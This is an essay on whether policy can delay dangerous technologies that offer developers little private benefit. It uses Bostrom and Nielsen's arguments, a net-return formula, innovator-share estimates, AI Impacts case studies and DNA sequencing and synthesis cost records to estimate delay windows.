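# Selective technology delay: which expensive technologies with little private benefit could be slowed by policy

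## What selective delay means and why it starts from private incentives

Selective technology delay means deliberately postponing one technology while most other research continues. Governments, research funders and scientists have tried it, usually because they feared irreversible harm. The work they have delayed or considered delaying includes experiments that make pathogens more dangerous, mirror life (cells built from mirror-image versions of the molecules in natural organisms), solar geoengineering (cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight into space), heritable genome editing (changes to an embryo's DNA that its descendants inherit) and artificial intelligence.

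Developers stand to gain far more from some of these technologies than from others. Many companies already sell artificial intelligence, and states want it for their armies, but nobody yet has much to sell that requires a living mirror-image bacterium. The case for selective delay rests on that difference. A policy that blocks an industry's profits has to be strong and stay strong, because people can make money by evading it. A much weaker policy may still delay a technology for years if it only has to discourage a few grant-funded laboratories.

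### Delay, bans and renunciation

Delay means that a technology arrives later than it otherwise would have. A ban is a rule that may cause a long delay, a short one or none. Its counterfactual delay is the gap between the arrival date with the policy and the date without it. Suppose a government outlaws a technique in 2030 and the technique appears in 2050. If it would have appeared in 2045 without the law, because no one would have paid to develop it sooner, the law delayed it by five years rather than the full twenty. A moratorium is an agreed, temporary halt to a kind of work, either for a fixed time or until researchers meet stated conditions.

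Permanently renouncing technology is much more ambitious than delaying it. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses this as technological relinquishment and considers it a poor general policy. Stopping technology altogether would require nearly ending invention everywhere, and he counts the resulting stagnation as a catastrophe in its own right. He is more favorable to curtailing specific lines of work, such as enriching uranium with lasers (laser isotope separation), which could be discouraged without restricting the rest of physics. A smaller or less power-hungry enrichment process would erode one of the main barriers to acquiring a nuclear weapon, while the benefit would be slightly cheaper nuclear energy.

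It also matters whether a policy delays research or use. Anders Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, a chapter that reviews many past attempts at control, observes that bans affect research and commerce more than the technologies themselves. Researchers mostly work in the open, for organisations that try to obey the law, and they depend on the rest of society for funds and prestige. Businesses avoid lawsuits, but criminals have no such reasons to stop. After decades of prohibition, people still make and take recreational drugs on a large scale, while scientific research into their use fell drastically and, for psychedelics, is only now recovering. Although prohibition failed to end drug use, its effect on research is rather encouraging for someone who wants to keep a technology from being invented, since at that stage it has researchers but no users.

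### Private benefit, social benefit and externalities

Whether researchers and firms keep developing a technology depends heavily on their private benefit, which can be very different from the benefit to everyone. Suppose a woman keeps bees and sells £300 of honey a year. That is her private benefit. The bees also pollinate her neighbours' apple trees, and the neighbours pick an extra £500 of fruit without paying her for it. The social benefit is £800. The neighbours' £500 is an externality, an effect on people other than the one who decides. Externalities can also be harmful, as when a bee stings the postman. If the hives cost £400 a year to run, she will probably give them up, although she and the neighbours together would gain by keeping them. If the honey brought in £600, she would probably keep them despite the harm to the postman.

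Like the beekeeper, developers of a technology respond to private benefit, but theirs includes more than money. Scientists work for reputation, and states pay for weapons that will never turn a profit. A technology with no commercial future can still offer a government a very large private benefit. The United States did not launch the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, to make money. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb four years after the war, and Bostrom thinks that even without its spies it would have succeeded within another year or two.

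### Bostrom's argument of 2002

The link between incentives and delay goes back to a short passage that Bostrom published in 2002, which Michael Nielsen reprints and analyzes paragraph by paragraph in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024). Bostrom wrote that it is "probably impossible" to prevent the development of a feasible technology with large commercial potential. No ban is watertight, because a ban in one country leaves other independent powers free to continue, and because limited surveillance lets people work unobserved, especially on technologies that need neither rare materials nor large factories.

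How much violations matter depends on the harm. Bostrom thought an imperfectly enforced rule may be enough for ozone-destroying chemicals. A single breach could wipe out humanity if it involved a destructive nanobot, a microscopic machine that copies itself in the wild.

Recent work on international relations is also pessimistic about agreement between states. According to *A theory of international technology regulation* (2025), uncertainty about a novel technology and the distribution of material capacities among countries create a severe collective action problem, in which states would gain from acting jointly but each has its own reasons not to, so robust cooperation fails to emerge.

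Bostrom argued that people can affect how fast technologies develop and potentially the order in which they arrive, so he did not conclude that policy is useless.

Bostrom's opening claim is that if a technology's commercial potential is large, prevention will probably fail. It follows that where prevention succeeds, the commercial potential was probably not large, which makes a small private benefit a necessary condition for stopping a technology. Extending this claim to delay requires two small changes. "Commercial potential" has to include military power and prestige, as the Manhattan Project illustrates. We also have to assume that the money and rivalry that defeat a ban would shorten any delay it might achieve. That assumption is reasonable, though Bostrom did not argue for it in the passage.

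Even if profitable technologies are hard to stop, unprofitable ones are not necessarily easy to stop, because factors other than profit may also make a technology hard to stop.

Two thought experiments in Bostrom's 2019 paper show why low private benefit is not always enough to prevent harm. In the first, anyone can set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. There would be no market for this, but cities would still be destroyed, because any large population contains a few people who want destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. This has not happened in the real world because a nuclear bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very difficult and expensive to produce. In the second, almost everyone on Earth can take some action that saves them a fraction of their annual income, and civilisation collapses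 if half of them do it. Bostrom suspects that a saving of less than 1 per cent might be enough to tempt half the world. So even a tiny private benefit can lead to disaster when an action is cheap and billions of people can take it. Sandberg's review of past bans is consistent with this, since weak demand is only one of several conditions under which they have worked.

### Nielsen's objection

Nielsen thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly. People are right to fit locks on their houses even though locks will not stop a determined burglar. Nielsen's more interesting objection is that Bostrom takes commercial potential as given. Opposition to nuclear power, for example, did not stop the whole industry, but it plausibly stopped or considerably delayed certain types of nuclear technology that had large commercial potential. Opponents made development so expensive that firms left whole classes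 of designs unexplored, so legislators did not have to outlaw them.

A defender of Bostrom could reply that those designs therefore had no large commercial potential after all. Nielsen anticipates this reply and argues that anyone who makes it concedes his point, which is that commercial potential is "far from intrinsic" to a technology and public sentiment can change it radically. The reply also makes Bostrom's claim impossible to refute, because any technology that someone manages to stop would count as unprofitable for that reason. The claim has content only if one estimates the private benefit before the policy takes effect, or estimates what it would have been without the policy.

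The nuclear example is weaker than it looks because Bostrom made an exception for technologies that depend on rare materials or large manufacturing plants, and a reactor depends on both. Nielsen also offers the case only as a plausible one and does not estimate how many years were lost.

Nielsen's other example concerns who gets a technology and when. The Dutch company ASML has a de facto monopoly on advanced photolithography, the process that prints circuits onto chips. In 2018 the United States pressed ASML to restrict sales to China. Nielsen guesses that replicating the company's advantage might take well over a decade, even though the potential profit is obvious. The restriction delays access for one group of buyers while the technology itself keeps advancing. Still, the example shows that a substantial delay is possible despite a large profit when a single supplier controls a step that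 others cannot easily copy.

The 2002 argument still holds as a rule of thumb that private benefit is the first thing to look at. Taxes, liability, public opinion and the withdrawal of subsidies can also change that benefit.

### If every capability arrives in the end

Someone might still object that delay is pointless because people will eventually invent everything. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) makes this idea precise as the technological completion conjecture, which says that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. The conjecture concerns capabilities rather than particular machines, so it implies that humanity would eventually be able to fly, but not that anyone would build an airship.

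On this view, a funder who neglects a field changes only when a capability arrives, because other fields keep improving instruments and general understanding. Eventually, either somebody reaches the capability by an indirect route, or the neglected direct route becomes so easy that a tiny effort suffices. Bostrom allows that the conjecture could be false, because some capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve however long people try, or people might never develop something they could have developed. Sandberg adds that it cannot hold for every conceivable machine, since the number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts while resources are finite. He finds that objection uninteresting, because what matters is whether a civilisation can get a significant capability once somebody wants it, who may be one person or a small group.

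But the conjecture gives no dates. Charles Babbage conceived a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and engineers had built most of it by 1991. Sandberg notes that workshops in Babbage's day could probably have made the parts accurately enough. More than 150 years passed between a feasible idea and a machine, without any ban. Sandberg calls such cases "sleeping beauties", known possibilities that have not yet received the right investment or effort. For a dangerous technology that earns its developers little, the comparable interval is the delay window, the years until development becomes cheap enough for someone willing to pay for it.

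Delaying a technology can be worthwhile even if it is certain to arrive eventually. Bostrom gives several reasons. The delay may allow protective technologies to arrive first, or at least soon after the dangerous one. Societies may also be getting better at handling dangerous inventions, in which case they would be better prepared for a later arrival. And even if disaster were unavoidable, many people would prefer it to come later. Sandberg uses imagined histories to show why the order of inventions matters. In one, vaccines come before long sea voyages and prevent enormous epidemics in the Americas. He sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after the voyages.

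The essay *"Slower tech development" can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* distinguishes three meanings of "slower". A technology that arrives in many small steps gives people more chances to notice the danger and prepare, whatever the final date. A policy can also push a dangerous technology further into the future without improving the order in which it and its protections arrive, if it delays the protective work by the same number of years. Delay only postpones the problem when protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction, or when the attacker keeps the advantage even after both technologies mature, and Bostrom himself says that differential timing cannot solve these cases.

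### Differential technology development

In his 2002 passage, Bostrom called the wider strategy differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangerous ones. In biotechnology, this meant promoting vaccines, drugs, sensors and diagnostics while delaying biological weapons as long as possible.

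Twenty years later Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, worked the idea into a proposal for people who fund and regulate research. Most efforts at responsible innovation, they argued, try to shape one technology at a time, whereas some technologies reduce the risks of others, so a government can look at the whole portfolio and adjust the relative timing. Climate policy already works like this when it favours low-emission energy. In Sandbrink and colleagues' own summary, risk-increasing technologies are those that do insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe, and three kinds of technology can counter them:

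- Safety technologies modify the risky technology itself. Sandberg, who is one of the co-authors, gives the example of equipment that captures carbon from a fossil-fuel power station.
- Defensive technologies leave the risky technology as it is and reduce the damage, as a vaccine does against an engineered virus.
- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk, as low-emission energy does in place of coal.

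The strategy only works if somebody can anticipate or identify a technology's effects and somebody can change its timing relative to other technologies. Sandbrink and colleagues judge that both are sometimes possible, and that the approach can still help late in the spread of some harmful technologies. Their December 2023 revision is more guarded and presents the approach as one way to generate options, which then need a fuller assessment. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), the journal version, has a new title but keeps the core, including the suggestion that it may be beneficial to "delay or halt" technologies that raise risk.

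Selective delay is the slowing half of this strategy, and not all of the strategy's proponents favour it. Sandberg accepts that slowing can be important but thinks speeding up protective technologies deserves more study, partly because controls have never been completely effective.

Nielsen has a more basic worry, that well-informed people cannot agree which technologies belong on which side. A missile shield protects a country but may also tempt it to strike first. In 2019 Bostrom warned against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate on their own, while others consider geoengineering a defence against climate change. In 2002 Bostrom listed superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, among the technologies to speed up, because it might help manage nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects that few people would agree now, and wonders how much such lists just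 reflect the worries of their time. Much earlier, the mathematician John von Neumann doubted that anyone could separate useful technologies from dangerous ones at all.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Part of this disagreement comes from looking so far ahead, but waiting for better evidence has a drawback too. A technology becomes harder to steer as its effects become clearer. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, who wrote about the social control of technology around 1980. In Sandberg's version, the people with a stake in a technology are rarely aware of it when they could influence it most. By the time they can see the harm, firms have invested, customers rely on the product, and whole professions have grown up around it.

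Differential development assumes that people can have some idea of which technologies are dangerous before inventing them. Bostrom pictures invention as drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys the civilisation that draws it. He concedes that the strategy only makes sense if people have some clue to a ball's colour before they draw it, such as a texture they can feel. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, goes further and proposes a "tech tree", a map of technologies that would show in advance where the dangerous ones lie.

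A low private benefit eases one side of the dilemma. If nobody is making money from a technology, the investors and customers who would defend it are slow to appear, so a modest policy can still work for longer. It doesn't ease the other side, which is ignorance about the technology's dangers. A halt to research can prolong that ignorance, because the experiments that would settle whether a danger is real are sometimes the ones researchers have agreed not to do.

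## How to tell whether anyone gains enough to build it

Before a firm spends money on a technology, it has to guess what it will get back. A simple version of that guess multiplies the payoff by the chance of getting it, reduces the result because the money arrives years later, and subtracts the cost:

net private return = p × s × V / (1 + r)^T − C

A firm's expected profit from developing a technology, in today's money, is psV/(1 + r)^T − C. V is the technology's social benefit, s is the captured share (the fraction of V that the developer can keep as profit), and p is the chance of success. T is the number of years until the payoff, and r is the discount rate, the yearly return the firm could earn by investing elsewhere. C is the development cost, assumed for simplicity to be paid at the start. If the result is negative, a firm that cares only about money will not proceed.

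### A worked example

Suppose a hypothetical technology would be worth $100 billion to the world. Developing it would cost a firm $500 million, with a one-in-five chance of success and a payoff after 15 years. The firm discounts at 10 per cent a year, so a dollar in 15 years is worth about 24 cents to it today.

If the firm can keep 2 per cent of the benefit, success would bring it $2 billion. Adjusting for the risk of failure reduces this to $400 million, and discounting reduces it to about $96 million. That is far below the cost, so no firm proceeds. If the firm can keep 30 per cent, the gain after both adjustments is about $1.44 billion, nearly three times the cost. The firm breaks even if it keeps a little over 10 per cent.

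In the 2 per cent case, a government that wants delay only has to avoid paying for the work itself. In the 30 per cent case, policy would need to add about 11 years of waiting to remove the incentive, because discounting over 26 years reduces the gain to about $500 million. Nearly tripling the cost or cutting the chance of success from 20 per cent to 7 per cent would have the same effect.

Extra waiting discourages investment only if it falls between the spending and the payoff, as when a regulator takes years to approve a finished product. A moratorium that postpones both by 11 years leaves the project just as attractive when it ends. The delay needed also depends on how patient the investor is. At a discount rate of 5 per cent, policy would have to add about 36 years.

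The formula leaves out harm to other people, because a firm can ignore that harm unless a court, a tax or its own reputation makes it pay. A negative result therefore doesn't show that a technology is dangerous, and many public goods that governments rightly subsidise would also get a negative result.

### How much innovators keep

In 2004 the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept only about 3 per cent of what society gained from the major new technologies of 1950 to 2000. In *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, Nordhaus (2005) made estimates for the US non-farm business economy and for major industries, and again found that the share was tiny. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) still use the 3 per cent figure as their point of comparison in *What is Generative AI Worth?*.

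The rest of the gain from an innovation goes to other people. Customers get more from a product than they pay for it, imitators copy it, and later inventors build on the idea. *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation* (Jones and Summers, 2022) describes these benefits, but it also describes forces that push firms to invest too much, such as business stealing, in which a firm profits by taking customers from a rival and society gains little.

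Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen's *Have R&D spillovers declined in the 21st century?* (2020) estimates how a firm's research affects its own output, the output of firms with similar technology, and the market value of its competitors. It puts the return on an extra dollar of research at 57.7 per cent for society and 13.6 per cent for the firm, or about four to one. On the paper's formula, only about 3.5 points of the firm's 13.6 are new output, and the other 10 are business stealing, gained at the expense of competitors. So a firm can have a good reason to develop something that adds little to V. The calculation assumes that all firms are alike and that the measured correlations are causal.

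Estimates for medicines are also low. Philipson and Jena (2005), in *Who Benefits from New Medical Technologies?*, found that innovators kept 5 per cent of the social surplus from the HIV/AIDS drugs introduced from the late 1980s onwards. *The Value of Medical Innovation Versus Industry Rewards* uses more than 9,000 cost-effectiveness measures and puts the median share for drugs at about 6 per cent. That figure assumes patients value a year of healthy life at $450,000, and a lower valuation would raise the share. Other published estimates for new drugs run from 2 to 41 per cent, so the 30 per cent in the example is high but within this range.

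Artificial intelligence shows why a low share can still be a strong incentive. In March 2026 Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked about 1,900 American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a randomly chosen sum between $1 and $500. From the answers they calculated an average value of $124.50 a month, which comes to $172 billion a year across all US users. The median was only about $11, so a small number of heavy users account for much of the total, and a flat subscription price will miss most of what they would pay. Worldwide consumer revenue in 2025 was about $14.2 billion. Even if all of it had come from Americans and had been pure profit, the companies would have kept about 8 per cent of the total. Collis made a similar comparison for 2024 and found that consumers received about 93 per cent of the gains. By July 2026 the yearly benefit to consumers had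 risen to $183 billion, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?*

People's answers about hypothetical offers are not very reliable, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a large factor to change the conclusion. The companies have built the technology even though they keep a small fraction of its very large benefit.

Innovators seem to keep a few per cent of the value of nearly everything they create, so a low captured share cannot by itself identify the technologies that are easy to delay. The incentive to develop a technology depends on whether the captured amount, s × V, is large compared with the cost, the risk and the wait. Estimates of the captured share also come mostly from technologies that somebody chose to develop. The share may well be lower for a technology that no firm has touched than for any of these, and nobody can measure that share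 in advance.

### Gains that are not profit on the final product

In the 2 per cent example, the firm falls about $400 million short. Any other benefit worth that much to whoever is paying would reverse the result.

An intermediate product could make development worthwhile for a firm before the final technology earns anything. Suppose that after five years the firm has an 80 per cent chance of owning a saleable tool that would earn it $1 billion. That prospect is worth about $500 million today, which covers the whole cost of development. A company that hopes to build human-level AI can likewise sell chatbots on the way. An analyst who looks only at the market for the finished technology will miss this and expect a long delay where there is none.

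Military value is harder to estimate. A weapon that helps one state harms its rival, so it may have no net social benefit and still be worth billions to the government that gets it first. That government may also develop the weapon in secret. AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, gives the Soviet biological weapons programme as its best example of a state pursuing something widely condemned because it thought it could get away with it.

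Scientists may pursue a technology that will never make money, because a discovery brings prestige to them and their institution, and someone else often pays the costs. Ideological funders pay because they want a technology to exist, so they need no financial return. During the COVID-19 pandemic, for example, the foundation Open Philanthropy supported advocacy for deliberately infecting vaccine volunteers, although it had no vaccine to sell.

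These backers differ in payoff and patience, so the analyst has to do the calculation separately for each. Development starts when the most willing backer decides to fund it. Even if a hundred firms consider a project hopeless, it will go ahead if one government or rich believer is prepared to lose the money.

### Three technologies that societies held back

AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* looked for evidence that societies can resist a technology despite a strong incentive to pursue it. Its cases are ones where somebody might have expected to gain substantially but held off because of concerns about harms that would not directly affect them. The researchers found candidates by brainstorming, asking other people and searching related literature, then picked promising ones and asked a standard set of questions about each.

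Jeffrey Heninger investigated solar geoengineering, nuclear power and human challenge trials in a series called *Resisted Technological Temptation* (2023). In a challenge trial, researchers give volunteers a candidate vaccine and then deliberately expose them to the disease, which is faster than waiting for them to catch it.

| Technology | Estimated value forgone | What one actor might have gained |
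|---|---|---|
| Solar geoengineering | $1–10 trillion a year worldwide by mid-century | About $10 billion a year for a large country |
| Nuclear power in the United States | $16 billion a year in cheaper electricity, plus thousands or tens of thousands of lives a year | No estimate for any one company |
| Challenge trials for COVID-19 vaccines | Trillions of dollars, and hundreds of thousands or millions of lives | Billions of dollars in extra profit for Pfizer or Moderna |

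AI Impacts made a rough estimate of the savings from nuclear power. It assumed that the United States, where safety rules have made reactors expensive, could build them as cheaply as South Korea, which would make nuclear electricity $20 per megawatt-hour cheaper than coal. Moving a fifth of American electricity from coal to nuclear would then save $16 billion a year. Coal supplied only about a fifth of American electricity in 2022, and replacing natural gas instead would save very little.

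AI Impacts estimated that challenge trials for vaccines would have taken two months, compared with four for Pfizer's and Moderna's trials. It divided an outside estimate of the pandemic's cost to the United States, $10–22 trillion, evenly over 25 months, which put the saving from two fewer months at $0.8–1.8 trillion. Multiplying by four gives a figure for the world. A more speculative plan, which would have skipped most of the preparation and exposed volunteers to people who were ill, might have saved six months.

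Geoengineering would directly cost only $1–10 billion a year. A large country would gain about $10 billion, but that is only 0.1 to 1 per cent of the worldwide benefit. AI Impacts found that other possible builders had weaker motives. A coastal city could protect itself by building levees for the same money or less. The largest oil companies might benefit if geoengineering relieved the pressure to abandon fossil fuels, but they would risk a public backlash and their net gain looks marginal.

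In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, Rick Korzekwa summed up the three cases but could not say whether the incentive to pursue the technologies was nearer to $10 billion or $1 trillion, because it is unclear who could have captured the value. He called this the biggest reason to doubt that the cases demonstrate strong resistance. But he noted that some of the gains were not dispersed, since drug companies spend billions a year on trials. Governments also pay for benefits they can't sell, as when they subsidise solar panels, so a large social benefit gives them some incentive.

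Korzekwa's doubt weakens the claim that societies can turn down enormous profits. It weakens the case for selective delay much less, because that case is that technologies should be easy to hold back when nobody can profit from them. Geoengineering fits that description, and challenge trials fit it to a lesser extent. Nuclear power fits it worst, because utilities had already built reactors and sold the electricity.

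AI Impacts looked for cases where people resisted a tempting technology, so its three examples show that this happens but not how often. AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists further candidates that nobody on the project had investigated, including airships, genetically modified crops and the use of nuclear explosives in construction. To learn how often people give in to the temptation, someone would have to collect cases where people feared a technology and built it anyway.

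### Whether delay shrinks as value rises

In the worked example, if the technology were ten times as valuable, policy would have to impose another 24 years of waiting. A rule that adds a fixed number of years will therefore stop a marginal project but not a very valuable one. The formula assumes the rule doesn't change, but people who stand to gain may get it weakened, and researchers disagree about how much this happens.

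In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu argue that AI able to replace most human labour could be worth so much that governments would be reluctant to restrict it, and that firms and states would have powerful reasons to remove or bypass any restrictions. The closest precedent they find is Britain's attempt to keep the machinery of the Industrial Revolution to itself by banning skilled workers from emigrating and manufacturers from exporting machines. People still smuggled out workers, machines and blueprints from the 1780s to the 1840s, and Parliament repealed the bans once they seemed futile. Erdil and Besiroglu therefore think regulation of AI will resemble nuclear arms control, which has been imperfect, more than the regulation of nuclear energy. They think regulation is unlikely to prevent explosive growth, but they don't rule it out.

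In the British example, the machines already existed and were visibly making people rich. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* argues that preventing an innovation is much easier than preventing its spread, and cites long pauses that existing institutions achieved in nuclear power, geoengineering and challenge trials. If that is right, the smuggling of looms is weak evidence about a technology that nobody has yet made work.

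A rule might also hold even when the technology it restricts is very valuable, because the people who enforce it may gain little from relaxing it. The ethics boards that review medical research get the blame if they approve a trial that goes badly but rarely share the credit for one that goes well, so they have little reason to become less strict when more is at stake.

The pandemic was a partial test of whether countries keep their rules when a technology suddenly becomes more valuable, as fast vaccines did within months. Russia and China relaxed some of their rules and approved vaccines before Western countries did. In the West, researchers ran the first COVID-19 challenge trial only after regulators had approved several vaccines by the usual route, and both Pfizer and the US drug regulator resisted political pressure for approval before the 2020 election. Such uneven restraint is worrying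 for a dangerous technology, because the most permissive country able to build it can determine when it arrives for everyone. In this case, though, the vaccines that came first were less effective.

How soon a technology makes money may matter as much as how much it makes. A reader who replied to *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* pointed out that a company can train and release an AI system within a year and perhaps break even a few years later, much sooner than a nuclear plant would. Politicians who restrict AI would therefore face people who are already losing money because of the restrictions.

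To settle the question, someone would need to compare a broad set of technologies by private value and counterfactual delay, which nobody has done yet. Much of the disagreement may come from two meanings of "value". Erdil and Besiroglu mean gains that a firm or an army could capture for itself, while most of the value in the AI Impacts cases would have gone to the public. Most plausibly, delay gets shorter as the gains a determined actor can capture increase, and benefits that nobody can keep for themselves shorten it much less.

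## What makes a technology expensive, and how long the expense lasts

A high development cost can put off people who would otherwise find a technology attractive, and it makes the technology easier to regulate. If a project costs $500 million, only governments, large companies and a few very rich foundations can pay for it, and a regulator can talk to all of them. If it costs $50,000, thousands of university laboratories could pay for it too. Expensive projects also tend to need large buildings, unusual equipment and many staff, which are hard to hide. If the expense comes from a rare input, inspectors can monitor that input instead of everyone who might want to use it.

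High costs make a technology easier to delay only while they last. Sequencing a human genome, for example, cost $95 million in 2001 and about $500 two decades later.

### The first success and the copies

The first team to do something pays for preparation and wrong turns that later teams can skip. The National Human Genome Research Institute, which funded much of the American work on the Human Genome Project, puts the cost of the first human genome sequence at between $500 million and $1 billion. In 2003, just as the project finished, the institute estimated that a second sequence of the same kind would cost about $50 million, or 10 to 20 times less. The second would be cheaper partly because the project had already spent tens or hundreds of millions of dollars on maps of the genome that showed where each piece belonged.

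A policy to stop anyone from developing a technology can rely on the cost of developing it for the first time. Once somebody has succeeded, the cost of copying matters more, and copying software costs almost nothing.

Nuclear weapons are the best example of a technology that remains expensive to copy. Sandberg notes that governments failed to protect the general "nuclear secrets". But a country that knows how a bomb works still has to obtain plutonium or enriched uranium, which takes costly plants unsuitable for other purposes. Other governments could therefore restrict the raw materials, processes and key components. Sandberg adds that non-proliferation has depended more on political pressure than on legal restrictions. The expense gave diplomats time and something to monitor, but they still had to apply that pressure. Cheap laser enrichment, which Bostrom wanted to discourage, would remove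 the advantage that the expense gave them.

### How long until someone can afford it

Suppose a technology costs C to develop today and the cost falls by a fraction f every year. After W years it will cost C(1 − f)^W. Let B be the budget of the likeliest willing developer, meaning someone who wants the technology and whom the policy has not put off. That developer can afford it once the cost has fallen to B:

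C(1 − f)^W = B

Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives the delay window:

W = ln(C/B) / −ln(1 − f)

The cost of a $500 million technology has to fall a hundredfold to fit a budget of $5 million. That takes about 90 years if the cost falls by 5 per cent a year, 21 years at 20 per cent and under 7 years at 50 per cent. The table shows the same calculation for other budgets.

| Budget of the likeliest willing developer | Cost falls 5% a year | Cost falls 20% a year | Cost falls 50% a year |
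|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | 135 years | 31 years | 10 years |
| $5 million | 90 years | 21 years | 7 years |
| $50 million | 45 years | 10 years | 3 years |

There is no window if a willing developer can already pay. A leaked or published method can shorten the window abruptly. When costs are falling by 20 per cent a year, a method that makes the work ten times cheaper, as with the second human genome, shortens the window by about 10 years.

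A policy that doubles the cost of a technology adds about 13 years to the window if costs are falling by 5 per cent a year, but only 3 years at 20 per cent and 1 year at 50 per cent. Slowing the fall in costs can add much more time. In the $5 million example, reducing the yearly fall from 20 to 10 per cent lengthens the window from 21 years to 44.

Budget growth also shortens long windows more than short ones. If the developer's budget rises by 5 per cent a year, the 21-year window shrinks to 17 years and the 90-year window to 46.

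Most projects also need several inputs whose costs fall at different speeds. Suppose half of the $500 million goes on something that gets 50 per cent cheaper every year, and the other half on something that gets only 5 per cent cheaper. The window is then 76 years, compared with 7 years if all the costs fell at the faster rate and 90 if they all fell at the slower one. It is this long because the first half of the cost soon becomes negligible, while the second half falls slowly. Rapid progress in one tool is therefore a poor guide to when a project will become affordable, unless that tool accounts for nearly all of the cost.

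### Reading DNA

Sequencing, or reading the order of the chemical bases in DNA, has a cost record long enough to test the formula. Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand's *Technological Change Driving Scientific Questions* lists the cost of sequencing a human genome at NHGRI-funded centres from September 2001 to May 2022. The cost fell by an average of about 44 per cent a year, but the rate varied greatly over that period.

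| Period | Cost at start | Cost at end | Average fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2001 to October 2007 | $95.3 million | $7.1 million | 35% |
| October 2007 to October 2011 | $7.1 million | $7,743 | 82% |
| October 2011 to May 2022 | $7,743 | $525 | 22% |

In October 2007, the formula would have predicted that a laboratory could sequence a human genome for $10,000 in about 15 years, based on the rate at which the cost had fallen over the previous six years. It took four years. In January 2008 the cost figures switched to a second generation of machines, and the cost more than halved within three months.

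A second analyst, in October 2011, extrapolates the 82 per cent rate and expects the cost to drop below $1,000 in a little over a year. It took more than seven years, until February 2019. The first forecast was nearly four times the actual time, and the second was a sixth of it.

The formula is just arithmetic. The errors came from assuming that f would stay the same, and the first analyst could not have foreseen the change from the record up to 2007. That analyst's error is the dangerous one for anyone relying on delay, because protective work planned for 15 years would have had to be ready in four. It seems wise to calculate the window for several values of f, including one that allows for a sudden change of method.

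The record also covers only some of the costs. According to NHGRI's *Cost Categories*, it includes labour, chemicals and machines, but leaves out technology development, quality control and most of the later analysis. The figures since 2008 also assume that the laboratory already has a reference human genome, so they show the cost of sequencing an additional genome and exclude the cost of producing the first. In October 2026 Ultima Genomics (2026) announced equipment that it said would enable a $60 genome, but that is a company's price and isn't comparable with these figures.

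### Writing DNA

The price of DNA synthesis, which means making DNA to order, fell for two decades and then stopped falling, at least on price lists. Rob Carlson has collected DNA prices since 2000, largely by phoning people in the industry. The table in Carlson (2022) lists a synthetic gene at $25 a base in 1999 and 2 cents a base in 2017, an average fall of about 33 per cent a year. At those prices, the DNA for a genome as long as that of the gut bacterium *E. coli*, about five million bases, would have fallen from $125 million to $100,000. Assembling it and getting it to work in a cell would cost extra.

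List prices have hardly changed since then. In 2020 the manufacturer Twist Bioscience told investors, under the heading *Synthetic biology products*, that its standard prices were 7 cents a base for uncloned genes and 9 cents for cloned ones. In 2026 its *Gene Synthesis* page gave the same starting prices. BioBricks' *Gene synthesis price, compared on published per-base rates* found four suppliers advertising between 7 and 15 cents in August 2026. These prices are higher than Carlson's figure for 2017, perhaps because large customers pay less than the list price, so the two series can't simply be joined. But if the price really is flat, f is zero, and a developer won't get cheaper genes by waiting.

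Carlson attributes the difficulty of selling synthetic DNA to how little of it customers need. Cheaper transistors led to much larger orders because every new phone needs its own, but a drug manufacturer needs only one correct copy of a gene, which cells will then copy for free. As the price per base fell, demand grew only about fast enough to keep the total value of the market level. Many suppliers sold DNA for less than it cost them to make, and went bankrupt. Carlson says of the whole trend that there is "no technological determinism here", and thinks prices may even rise at times.

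It is also hard to tell at the time how fast prices are falling. In *On DNA and Transistors*, a post from around 2016, Carlson thought that gene prices were falling by only about 5 per cent a year. The later table shows them dropping from 15 cents to 3 cents between 2014 and 2016. The list price may also be a poor guide to the underlying cost. Manufacturers now assemble genes from short strands that they make in tiny volumes on arrays, and *DNA Synthesis and Sequencing Costs and Productivity for 2025 (2025)* reports claims that these strands cost between a thousandth of a cent and a tenth of a cent a base. If so, a new competitor might be able to cut the price of finished genes very quickly.

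A technology can become cheaper even while one company dominates the market. In 2014 Carlson blamed a plateau in sequencing prices on the dominance of one manufacturer, Illumina, and expected no substantial fall until a serious rival appeared. The NHGRI figures show the same plateau, with a genome costing $5,901 in April 2012 and still $4,211 three years later. By July 2015 the cost had fallen to $1,363 because of a new machine from Illumina itself.

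### Learning by building, and borrowed tools

Costs fall partly because people learn by building. For many products, each doubling of the total number ever made reduces the cost per unit by a roughly constant percentage. If that percentage is 20, the cost falls by a fifth when the total goes from one unit to two, then by a fifth again from two to four and from four to eight. These savings depend on how much people have built rather than on how many years have passed, so they stop if building stops.

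The sequencing centres learned in this way. In *The NHGRI Genome Sequencing Cost Curve*, Wetterstrand and LoTempio describe "experience curve effects", in which a second attempt tends to be cheaper or easier than the first. NHGRI increased its budget for these centres from $23 million in 1996 to $199 million in 2002, and favoured large, stable centres so that they could benefit from scale. Staff found better ways to prepare samples and used chemicals more efficiently. But Felsenfeld and Wetterstrand attribute most of the fall in cost to better machines, especially after about 2007.

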